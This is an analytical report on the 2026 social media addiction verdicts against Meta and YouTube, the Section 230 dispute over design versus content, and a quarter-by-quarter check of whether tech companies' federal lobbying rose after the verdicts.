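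Other courts have divided on such claims. Biedscheid found no binding precedent and relied on decisions from elsewhere. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a suit over a filter that displayed a user's speed and, the plaintiffs said, encouraged reckless driving. In 2025 Nevada's highest court let a claim about TikTok's addictive features proceed. But the same year, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 protected the dating app Grindr from a design claim over the rape of an underage boy by an adult he met through the app, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026). The Snapchat precedent is also an imperfect match for K.G.M.'s case, because a speed filter can encourage dangerous driving without showing other people's posts, while infinite scroll needs those posts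 to work.

### The objection that design is speech

Some of the sharpest criticism of the verdicts came from people who dislike Meta. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company but argues that the verdicts endanger every site that hosts users' posts. He imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content, and that lawyers are using "design" as a new name for publishing.

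Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Bellwether Trial* (2026) that social media consists of other people's content and that arranging that content is an editorial decision. He calls the line between design and publishing "illusory".

If they are right, the theory applies to far more sites than Meta's, because a forum that emails its members about replies has also made a design choice that brings people back. Masnick argues that Section 230 protects small sites mainly because it lets judges dismiss weak suits early, before the legal costs ruin the defendant. A forum for people with a chronic illness cannot pay for a trial of six or seven weeks, as Meta can.

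Other critics expect the large platforms to respond by restricting lawful speech. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Bloomberg Government that services cannot tell which posts will harm which users, so they may remove anything about mental health, including posts about suicide prevention. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, predicts that platforms will check everyone's identity to keep teenagers out, which would end anonymity online. Groups that object on speech grounds range from the Cato Institute, on the free-market right, to Fight for the Future, on the left.

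The plaintiffs answer that they are not suing over speech. New Mexico's lawyers told Biedscheid in 2024 that their complaint concerned Meta's role in pushing content out through its algorithms, the El Paso television station KVIA reported. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents K.G.M., argues in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that the companies' executives made deliberate design choices and that Section 230 is "no longer a safe harbor" for them.

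Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, by the journalist Casey Newton, gives a better reply to the paint example by reversing it. Newton imagines a feed that keeps all its posts about self-harm and eating disorders, but users must tap a button to see each new post, videos do not start by themselves, and the app sends no notifications. Newton thinks it is obvious that fewer people would be harmed.

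Masnick's thought experiment suggests that there is no harm without content, and Newton's suggests that design affects how much harm the same content does. Both can be right. Kuhl's reasoning needs only Newton's point, because a cause can be substantial without being sufficient on its own. Masnick's argument is stronger when the feature at issue is a recommendation algorithm, because changing the algorithm changes which posts people see, while banning notifications after midnight leaves every post available. Newton concedes that design and content lie on a spectrum, and he would start with mechanical features such as autoplay.

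Masnick also treats the two verdicts as based on one theory, which overlooks the deception claims in New Mexico. Half of the $375 million was for false or misleading statements, and that half poses little risk to a small forum that has made no false promises about children's safety.

His concern about encryption is harder to answer. New Mexico argued that Meta had endangered children by encrypting private messages, which prevents the company and the police from reading them. But encryption also protects people from stalkers and hostile governments, and a company has a reason to drop it if it expects encryption to be used as evidence of wrongdoing. Newton shares this worry, although he is glad that the juries found design features defective and considers encryption tangential to the case. Masnick similarly warns that if juries treat employees' warnings in internal memos as proof of guilt,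 companies may stop asking their staff to look for risks.

Researchers have not settled whether social media causes mental health problems in teenagers, but Masnick goes too far when he writes that they have looked for a causal link and failed every time. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico in the second phase, said that most studies that follow adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression. She also cited experiments in which people who cut back became less lonely and depressed. Zuckerberg, however, testified that existing research had not proved that social media harms mental health, and American psychiatry's standard manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Even strong evidence about teenagers in general would not show why one particular girl became ill, so the jury had to rely on her testimony, her records and the experts to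 decide that.

### Why a $6 million verdict matters

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether trial, in which one case from a large group of similar ones is tried to show how the rest may go. About 2,000 other suits by parents and school districts were pending, according to Michigan Public. More than 40 state attorneys general had also sued Meta, and a federal court in Oakland, California, had chosen six school districts for its own bellwether trials.

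The verdict does not bind any other jury, but lawyers on both sides can use it to judge what the remaining cases are worth and whether to settle. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the award alone was not a huge amount for Meta or YouTube, and that the thousands of cases still pending mattered most.

As a rough estimate, if all 2,000 suits ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $12 billion, and Meta's 70 percent would be $8.4 billion, or about 4 percent of its 2025 revenue. The real figure could be far lower, because many plaintiffs will lose or settle for less, and a school district's claim is different from a teenager's. It could also be higher. Goldman puts the damages at stake at possibly "many tens of billions of dollars", assuming many more people sue. Reaching even $20 billion would take more than 3,300 awards of $6 million.

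Goldman also cautions against generalizing from one verdict. The next plaintiffs will have different histories, the lawyers will adjust their arguments, and a jury that split ten to two might easily have decided the other way with different members. An appeals court could also reject the design theory, which would damage most of the pending cases.

So Meta and Google had a much stronger reason to seek protection from Congress than having to pay $6 million, but they had that reason well before March. Kuhl had let the design claims proceed in 2023, and in May 2024 Biedscheid had refused to dismiss New Mexico's suit. By mid-January 2026 both judges had also refused to end the cases without a trial; the New Mexico Political Report (2026) covered Biedscheid's refusal. Lobbying earlier in the quarter could therefore have been a response to the coming trials, and only six days of the quarter remained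 after the Los Angeles verdict.

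## April 2026: what Issue One reported, and what its figures show

Issue One published *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* on 21 April 2026, four weeks after the verdicts. It reported that "11 key technology, social media, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies" and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter, or about $226,000 a day. It also counted 307 lobbyists working for six of the companies, and more than $190 million for super PACs.

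Alix Fraser, Issue One's vice president of advocacy, said that the companies had "opened the floodgates" instead of changing course after their losses in court. But Issue One's figures show that total lobbying spending barely rose, and Meta's fell. If the losses explained the lobbying, there should have been a larger increase, mainly at the companies that lost.

Readers who finished the analysis could see that Meta spent less than a year earlier. The accompanying press release, Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026), repeats the total, the number of lobbyists and Fraser's comments, but gives no figure for any single company's spending, so a journalist working only from the release would not have learned of Meta's decline.

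### What the $20 million covers

Issue One refers to 11 companies, but its figures cover nine companies and two trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice, which together spent about $20.3 million. An average of $226,000 a day over the quarter's 90 days gives the same total, so the total cannot include significant spending by two more companies. Issue One probably meant 11 organisations.

The table compares their spending with the first quarter of 2025, in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's analysis of that quarter, *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* (Minkin, 2025), and from Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025). Nvidia's is calculated from the 37 percent rise that Issue One reported. Snap's is approximate because it is Minkin's total for six companies minus the figures for the other five.

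| Organisation | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 7.08 | −11% |
| Alphabet | 3.8 | 4.13 | +9% |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 2.6 | +8% |
| ByteDance | 2.83 | about 1.6 | −45% |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.56 | +333% |
| Nvidia | 0.94 | 1.29 | +37% |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.02 | +82% |
| Snap | about 0.3 | 0.40 | a modest rise |
| X | 0.17 | 0.19 | +12% |
| TechNet | 0.57 | 0.37 | −35% |
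| NetChoice | 0.11 | 0.06 | −45% |
| Total | about 20.0 | about 20.3 | about +1% |

The count leaves out Amazon and Apple. Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than Alphabet, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Including Amazon would make the total much larger but hardly change the trend, because the company spent $4.3 million a year earlier.

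The 307 lobbyists worked for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The number covers everyone who lobbied for the six companies during the quarter, including long-standing staff, although Issue One wrote that the companies "hired" them, which could suggest a recruitment drive. Thirty of them worked for outside firms with at least two of the six as clients. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86, so each had roughly one for every six members of Congress. Meta's total was one more than Minkin had counted a year earlier.

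### Whether lobbying rose

The eleven organisations spent about $300,000, or about 1 percent, more than in the first quarter of 2025. The true increase could be smaller, because Minkin gives the total for the six companies only as "more than $17.5 million". After inflation, spending probably fell slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the "lobbying surge" that Issue One described.

As with the yearly totals, Issue One's changing list of companies exaggerates the trend. Its headline figure rose 14 percent, from $17.5 million for six companies to $20 million for eleven organisations. But the original six (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, ByteDance, X and Snap) spent about $16 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 9 percent less than a year earlier.

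Minkin called the 2025 spending a "lobbying blitz", and Issue One used the same phrase in 2026. The amount of lobbying was similar in both years, but the explanation for it changed. The 2025 explanation was that a new Congress was setting its priorities on privacy and children's safety.

Later figures support the recount. In July, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put the same group's spending for the first half of the year at $41.8 million. Subtracting its figures for April to June leaves $20.3 million for the first quarter. The July analysis also found that spending rose 10 percent over the first half of 2025, and nearly all of that rise came after March.

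### Spending by the companies that lost

Meta had the most to fear from the two trials, and its lobbying spending fell by about $900,000 between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the $8 million Meta spent in the first quarter of 2025 was a quarterly record for the company. But its 2026 spending was also below the $7.6 million it spent in the first quarter of 2024.

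Alphabet's spending rose by $330,000 based on Minkin's figure for 2025, or by about $400,000 according to Munis. The increase seems unrelated to YouTube. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis and files separately, increased its lobbying spending from $520,000 to $930,000, according to LegiList's *Waymo LLC*. That $410,000 increase is enough to account for all of Alphabet's. All 30 Waymo reports listed there cover transportation, and only one covers consumer safety.

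Google's own lobbying spending fell slightly, from about $3 million to $2.86 million, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data site that republishes lobbying filings. So neither business that lost in court spent more on federal lobbying than a year before.

The result is similar for all the companies that K.G.M. sued. Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance and Snap together spent about $13.2 million, roughly 12 percent less than in the first quarter of 2025. ByteDance's cut accounts for most of that fall. It had a reason to spend less because it completed the TikTok deal in January 2026 and no longer had a ban to fight.

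The trade associations, which could have lobbied on the defendants' behalf, also cut their spending. TechNet spent $200,000 less than a year earlier, and NetChoice spent $50,000 less. NetChoice's lobbying reports do not include what it spends on challenging state laws in court.

### The rise at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $3.9 million, about $2 million more than in the first quarter of 2025. None of them was a defendant in either trial. The other eight organisations cut their spending by about 10 percent, which cancelled out most of the increase. Anthropic's spending rose by $1.2 million, and ByteDance's fell by almost exactly the same amount.

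Anthropic's spending on lobbying had been growing since the first quarter of 2024, when it was $100,000, according to Legilist. After a dip at the end of 2025, it nearly doubled, from $840,000 to $1.56 million. A jump that large needs its own explanation, and Axios offered a good one. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which uses of its AI it would permit in classified work, and it lobbied on subjects including defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy".

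OpenAI also spent more on lobbying that quarter than in any before it. Axios reports that it lobbied on AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. This list offers little evidence that OpenAI feared juries would apply the reasoning of the social media verdicts to chatbots.

Nvidia lobbied on export controls, as it had in 2025. Its lobbying report also covers energy, defence and the workforce, and lists no bill on children's safety. Axios described Nvidia's spending as steady, while Issue One reported a rise of 37 percent. Both descriptions are defensible, because the $1.29 million Nvidia spent was well above its spending in the first quarter of 2025 but close to that year's quarterly average of $1.24 million. It was also less than the $1.46 million that Quiver Quantitative shows for the last quarter of 2025.

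### How Fortune and Axios presented the figures

Two news outlets covered the filings differently from Issue One. Munis's 23 April article in Fortune used Issue One's figures but did not mention the verdicts. It discussed the lobbying alongside technology executives' visits to the White House, the growth of the AI companies and public unease about data centres. It did report that Meta had spent about $900,000 less than it had a year earlier.

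Munis also wrote that big technology companies, especially the AI companies, were spending more than ever. This was true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta had set its record a year earlier, and Nvidia had spent more in the previous quarter.

Michael Beckel, Issue One's director of money in politics reform, gave Munis a more ordinary explanation than his group's analysis did. He said companies in every sector "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". This fits the first-quarter filings better than damage control does, because it explains why Anthropic and Nvidia lobby too. It does not explain changes from one quarter to the next, but Meta's spending had not risen year over year, so there was no annual increase to attribute to the verdicts.

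The Fortune article also reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill under which developers of the most advanced AI would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB3261, that would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. AI companies therefore had reasons to lobby about liability regardless of what juries decided about Instagram.

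Axios treated the filings mainly as news about AI companies and put Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the headline. It did not mention the verdicts either. Its percentages differ slightly from Issue One's because it rounded the dollar amounts first, so it reported Anthropic's rise as 344 percent instead of 333 percent. Axios also reported that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that Issue One did not count, had spent $420,000, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

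Neither article includes a comment from any of the companies about why they spent what they did. All eight companies in Issue One's count for 2025 also declined to comment on it or did not respond, according to Raw Story. Companies seldom explain their lobbying budgets, so their silence is weak evidence of anything, but it leaves Issue One's account of their motives without a direct answer.

### The dates

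The New Mexico verdict came on the 83rd day of a 90-day quarter. If the eleven organisations spent at an even daily rate, they had spent about $18.8 million by the end of that day and spent another $1.6 million in the remaining week. The Los Angeles verdict came the next day, a Wednesday, leaving four working days in the quarter.

A company cannot change its lobbying costs much in four working days, because most of the money goes on salaries and outside firms' fees, which companies usually agree in advance. Even if Meta had doubled its daily spending as soon as it lost in New Mexico, this would have added only about $550,000, or 8 percent, to its spending for the quarter. Its lobbying spending rose by more than that between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when there was no verdict.

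By the same arithmetic, critics of Issue One cannot conclude from Meta's lower total that Meta ignored the verdicts, because a quick reaction in the last week of March would not show up in it. First-quarter filings can hardly reveal any response to the verdicts, so they were the wrong evidence for Issue One to use.

### Whether the companies spent in anticipation

Issue One could reply that the companies did not need to wait for the verdicts to lobby. They knew by mid-January that both cases would go to trial, and the trials took up about half of the quarter. A company that expects to lose has good reason to seek help from Congress beforehand, while it can still say that no jury has found it liable.

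Meta's spending gives this argument some support. It rose 9 percent, from $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $7.08 million in the first quarter of 2026, as the trials approached and then began. Together, the eight companies in Issue One's count for 2025 spent about $18.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than their 2025 average of about $17.8 million a quarter.

But Meta often spends more at the start of the year. It spent about 60 percent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024 than in the previous quarter, and the first quarter was also its most expensive in 2025. Google's lobbying spending fell by 15 percent as the Los Angeles trial drew near, from the $3.35 million that Quiver Quantitative shows for the last quarter of 2025. Google had less at stake because it was not a defendant in New Mexico, but the fall still counts against the idea that the defendants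 were preparing for defeat.

Meta's record lobbying quarter in early 2025 is a better example of a company that may have spent more because a trial was coming. It came just before the FTC's antitrust case against Meta went to trial, and Axios connected the two. But the trial was only one possible cause, because Congress was new and was considering many technology bills. If Meta does lobby more before big trials, the increase was larger before the FTC case, which it won, than before the two cases it lost.

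The subjects of Meta's lobbying are more informative than the spending totals. Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 21 July 2025, lists Section 230, the Kids Online Safety Act, and "intermediary liability, both civil and criminal", meaning an online service's responsibility for what its users do. Meta was therefore lobbying on its legal exposure eight months before the verdicts. This is consistent with Meta anticipating them, but also with routine lobbying by a social media company, and Meta had worked on these subjects for years.

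The list of child and teen safety bills Meta lobbied on had grown from five or six to about 20 by the first quarter of 2026, judging by the filing that Quiver Quantitative reproduces. The additions include the Stop the Scroll Act and a bill on young people's exposure to social media, both close to the issues in the Los Angeles trial. But most of the additions are House bills that did not exist in July 2025, so the list grew mainly because members of Congress had written more bills. Google lobbied on many of the same bills. Axios found that Microsoft also lobbied on children's online safety, although it was not a defendant in either case.

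A company can also shift its lobbying towards liability without spending more, and its lobbying reports would not show the change because they do not divide the total by subject. A short clause giving platforms immunity could be worth billions of dollars to the company and cost very little to propose. Insurance Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), a Reuters story from June, reports that Meta asked Congress for such immunity. This is much stronger evidence of a link between the lawsuits and Meta's lobbying than any of the first-quarter totals, though Issue One could not have cited it in April.

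If anticipation explains the spending, the claim changes: the cause would be years of litigation, and the verdicts would be one event in it. This explanation is also hard to disprove, because New Mexico sued in 2023 and almost anything Meta has spent since could count as preparation. Meta's one additional lobbyist isn't specific enough evidence. A convincing case would need, for example, new lobbyists who worked only on liability, or a burst of hiring like Google's at the start of the 2011 antitrust investigation.

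### The wider claim

Issue One accused technology companies of running an operation to change legislation "at the state and federal level", influence the White House and defeat unfriendly candidates. The nearly flat total covers only federal lobbying, so it does not refute the other parts of the accusation.

Issue One pointed out in July that Mark Zuckerberg had been appointed to a council advising the White House on AI within hours of the verdicts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Oracle's executive chairman, Larry Ellison, and the investor Marc Andreessen joined the same council. The appointment is good evidence that Meta had access to the administration despite its losses in court, but little evidence of a response to them, since an administration could hardly choose and announce a council's members in a few hours.

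The $190 million in super PAC money in the claim is more than nine times the lobbying total. Issue One did not break it down by donor or date in its April analysis. Beckel told Munis that "major AI players" were investing almost $200 million, which would mean much of the money came from companies that had not been on trial. The super PACs' regular reports available by then covered only donations received no later than a week after the first verdict.

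## April to October 2026: federal lobbying after the verdicts

Meta's federal lobbying reports show little or no increase in spending after it lost in court. The company spent $5.99 million from April to June 2026, according to the reports due on 20 July, which were the first to cover a whole quarter after the verdicts. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, covered by the October reports. Each amount was no more than about 1 percent above the same quarter of 2025.

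Google's federal lobbying spending in the second quarter was roughly 15 percent higher than a year earlier. Spending grew fastest at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which were not defendants in either trial and had been making similar increases before the verdicts.

### The second quarter

The organisations in Issue One's April count spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to its July analysis. Its press release *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* gave an increase of 8 percent because it came out before TikTok's late filing.

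The companies spent about $21.5 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, up from $20.3 million in the first. A subheading in the July analysis wrongly gives the total for both quarters, $41.8 million, as the figure for April through June, which makes it look as if the companies doubled their lobbying right after the verdicts.

The second-quarter total was about $3.5 million higher than a year earlier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia accounted for about $2.2 million of the increase. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million, more than double its spending in the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, each close to double its year-earlier amount. Google's spending rose by roughly $500,000 and Meta's by $30,000.

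Alphabet as a whole spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter, up from $4.13 million in the first, and increased its lobbyists from 88 to 111. Meta's number of lobbyists stayed at 86. Alphabet's increase of 23 was larger than the total increase of 17 across all six companies in Issue One's count, from 307 to 324. Google also reacted to the 2011 antitrust investigation by quickly hiring lobbyists, so Alphabet's hiring is the best sign in the second-quarter figures that a defendant company responded to the verdicts.

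The evidence is still weak, because Issue One does not say who Alphabet's new lobbyists were or what they worked on. Google's own reports name seven lobbyists on consumer issues, which include child safety, in both the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Most of the additions therefore probably work for outside firms or other Alphabet businesses. Waymo, one of those businesses, had already accounted for all of Alphabet's year-on-year increase in the first quarter.

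### The third quarter, and why POGO's totals are higher

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

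Those percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures Issue One took from their reports total only $4.4 million. POGO probably counted outside firms' fees twice by adding those firms' reports to the companies' own.

Other totals support this explanation. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives nearly $6 million in its headline for the same three companies in the third quarter. POGO calculates that they have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, while the companies' own reports add up to about $28 million.

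Double counting inflates POGO's totals much more than its annual growth rate. By the lower figures, the three companies spent about 55 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, close to POGO's 61 percent.

### Comparing each quarter with the year before

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta spent 15 percent less on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Meta tends to spend most at the start of the year, and its spending also fell by about 26 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, when there was no verdict. Any effect of the verdicts therefore has to be separated from the usual spring decline, most of which can be removed by comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year.

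Meta's growth in the second quarter of 2026 is either 0.5 percent or 4 percent, depending on which figure is used for the same quarter of 2025. Meta first reported $5.77 million for that quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, and Axios (2025) rounded this to $5.8 million. A later filing, which Quiver Quantitative also reproduces, raised it to $5.96 million, which gives the lower growth rate. The later figure is almost certainly right, because with it Meta's four quarters add up to its annual total of $26.29 million.

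The table compares spending in millions of dollars, with the 2025 figure first in each cell. It relies on the companies' own reports to the Senate, so Google's row leaves out Waymo and Alphabet's other subsidiaries. The 2025 figures for the second and third quarters come from Quiver Quantitative, Legis1, Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Quartz gives Meta's and Amazon's totals for the second quarter of 2026.

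| Company | Defendant in March? | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | 8.0 to 7.08 (−11%) | 5.96 to 5.99 (+0.5%) | 5.84 to 5.9 (+1%) |
| Google | Yes | 3.0 to 2.86 (−5%) | 3.17 to about 3.6 (+15%) | 3.6 to – |
| Amazon | No | 4.3 to 4.4 (+2%) | 4.5 to 4.36 (−3%) | 4.4 to – |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia | No | 1.9 to 3.9 (+108%) | 2.2 to 4.4 (+102%) | 3.8 to nearly 6 (about +55%) |

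A dash means the sources give no figure. Google's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is its half-year total minus its first-quarter spending. The half-year total, about $6.5 million, comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. OpenAI's and Nvidia's figures for the second quarter of 2025 are their annual totals minus the other three quarters.

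In the two full quarters after the verdicts, Meta spent $11.9 million on federal lobbying, up from $11.8 million in the same six months of 2025. Inflation alone would account for the increase.

Google's increase is larger, but it returned the company's spending to an earlier level. Google spent about $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, months before either trial. Digi.no describes Google's spending in the first half of 2026 as about the same as in previous years.

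In each of the three quarters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $2 million more on federal lobbying than a year earlier. The New Mexico jury reached its verdict near the end of the first of those quarters. Because the increase was about the same before and after March, the verdicts are unlikely to explain it.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

The table is good evidence against a large jump in Meta's lobbying budget, but it cannot show what Meta would have spent if it had won. Meta's spending was 11 percent below the previous year's in the first quarter and level with it in the second, so a defender of Issue One could argue that the verdicts stopped Meta from cutting back further.

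However, almost any first quarter would look low beside Meta's record spending in early 2025. Amazon, another large company with many of the same interests in Washington, had no part in the trials, so it offers a rough comparison. Its spending fell by 3 percent in the second quarter, while Meta's stayed level. If Meta's spending would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, the verdicts added about $200,000 to it that quarter.

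Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia make a poor comparison group, because they were expanding from small lobbying operations and had their own disputes with the government. Microsoft is a better comparison. Digi.no reports that Microsoft's half-year spending, like Google's, was close to that of earlier years.

The verdicts could also have led companies that were never on trial to lobby more. On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, leading Republicans in the House and Senate said the two trials made new rules to protect children online more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Youth Safety Verdicts Drive Calls for Hill Action* (2026). Such rules would apply to Meta, but also to companies that had won their cases or had never been sued. Comparing defendants with other companies would miss an effect on both groups. But that effect should appear in Amazon's and Microsoft's spending,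 which shows little sign of it.

### Other reasons to lobby

AI companies would have had good reason to hire lobbyists even if Meta had won both trials, because many federal proposals on AI were under discussion. POGO cites a list by the American Action Forum, a policy group, of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from the technology. Quartz reports that proposals under discussion in Washington range from voluntary standards to partial government ownership of AI companies. President Trump had also signed an executive order asking companies to give the government 30 days to review new models before releasing them.

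Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that the companies are spending so much because the public is demanding regulation. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so his claim that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation goes too far. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, among other subjects, in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

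Anthropic also lobbied on export controls on AI chips, which remain the most plausible reason for Nvidia's spending. That spending did not rise steadily, though. According to 24 Orë, it fell slightly from the first quarter to the second, then reached a record in the third.

Data centres led technology companies to lobby on energy policy too. According to Digi.no's summary, the Financial Times reported that the leading AI companies were trying to shape the rules for data centres and for controls on advanced models. It also cited lobbyists and political experts who thought the industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington. That would explain a steady rise in spending better than any single event.

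Stan suggests two other motives, the November midterm elections and the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has reason to avoid a hostile new law. But the subjects Stan lists from the two companies' reports are cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, none of which is specific to a share sale.

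The midterms are a weak explanation for lobbying in particular. If an approaching election made companies lobby more, most lobbying firms should have earned more in the third quarter, but Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports that some had record revenue while others' federal lobbying income fell. Companies that want to influence an election can also give money to super PACs, which affects the result more directly than lobbying does.

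The evidence that the listings and the midterms explain the lobbying is mainly their timing, and reliance on timing is also the main weakness of Issue One's explanation. There is stronger evidence for AI regulation, chips and data centres because companies name these subjects in their lobbying reports. These subjects also matter to the defendant companies. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

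### What Google and Meta lobbied on

Google was already lobbying on liability and children's safety at least two months before the juries reached their verdicts. Its *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025, signed on 20 January 2026, included "Internet intermediary liability", the Kids Online Safety Act and more than 20 other bills on children's safety. If the verdicts changed Google's priorities, this list should have changed afterwards, even if its budget did not.

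Google's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 has nearly 50 additional entries for bills, but only four concern children's safety. Three are bills about people who prey on children. The fourth is the KIDS Act, which combines several earlier proposals, including the Kids Online Safety Act. The House passed it on 29 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), so Google had a reason to lobby on it that quarter.

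Most of the other additions are unrelated to the trials. More than 20 appear under labour and competition, and many of those would train workers to use AI. Six deal with scams. Google also added the SAFE Chips Act, the Data Center Transparency Act and a bill on energy prices. Child safety therefore made up a smaller share of Google's list after the verdicts than before.

The number of bills is a crude measure of effort, since Google may have spent more time on the KIDS Act than on all the workforce bills combined. Of the seven lobbyists named in the reports as working on consumer issues, one left and one arrived between the two reports. The newcomer also worked on copyright, trade, taxes and energy, which does not suggest that Google hired a specialist in liability.

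Most of the growth in Meta's list of child-safety bills also came before the trials. An undated Meta report on congress.wiki, a website that republishes lobbying records, already lists nearly all of the child-safety bills in the company's filing for the first quarter of 2026. It almost certainly covers the last quarter of 2025, because it includes the defence bill for 2026 and many of the House bills in Google's report for late 2025.

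These lists also don't show what a company wants from a bill, because companies report the same title whether they oppose the bill, support it or want to amend it. Meta helped to derail the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 and continued to oppose it in 2025, but reportedly dropped its opposition in 2026 as part of a wider deal, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). In June, Insurance Journal reported that Meta had sought immunity from child-harm claims through the same bill. Neither development would have changed how the bill appeared in Meta's lobbying reports.

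### Research on lobbying under pressure

Research gives some reason to expect companies to respond to a threat by changing the issues they lobby on rather than how much they spend. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) examined American companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that those that lobby in one year tend to keep doing so. When the rules on visas for skilled foreign workers changed, the companies that began to lobby on immigration were mainly ones that depended on those visas and already lobbied on something else. Meta was in a similar position in March 2026, with 86 lobbyists who could take up a new issue.

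*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2011) examined large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. The companies spent 29 percent more on lobbying while they were committing fraud than at other times, and those that lobbied escaped detection for longer. This fits the idea that companies lobby before a legal problem becomes public, as well as after they lose in court. The comparison is loose, because a company hiding a fraud knows something the authorities do not, while New Mexico had been suing Meta openly since 2023.

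Extra lobbying may not achieve much. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak connection between the money on each side and the outcome. The side defending existing policy had a large advantage, mostly because it is hard to get Congress to act.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and also found that lobbying spending changed a bill's chance of becoming law only very slightly. Yet the average return on that spending was more than 130 percent, because the bills were worth so much to the companies.

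If the 2,000 or so pending suits all ended in awards like K.G.M.'s, Meta's share would be about $8.4 billion. Lobbying that raised the chance of complete immunity from those suits by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $8.4 million, more than Meta's federal lobbying budget for the second quarter. So Meta had good reason to ask for immunity even if it was unlikely to get it. The advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues describe would help Meta block a new child-safety law, but it would work against a request for immunity, because Congress would have to pass a law to grant it.

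## April to December 2026: legal immunity, child-safety bills and state AI laws in Congress

By June 2026 Meta had asked Congress to give online companies immunity from state-law claims over children's safety, and lawmakers showed no sign of agreeing. Large technology companies also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which it had twice declined to do in 2025. The two requests became linked because the White House was negotiating a package that would combine child-safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. Meta had more success gaining access to the White House. Its chief executive joined an advisory council there and, according to Politico, avoided a Senate hearing with the administration's help.

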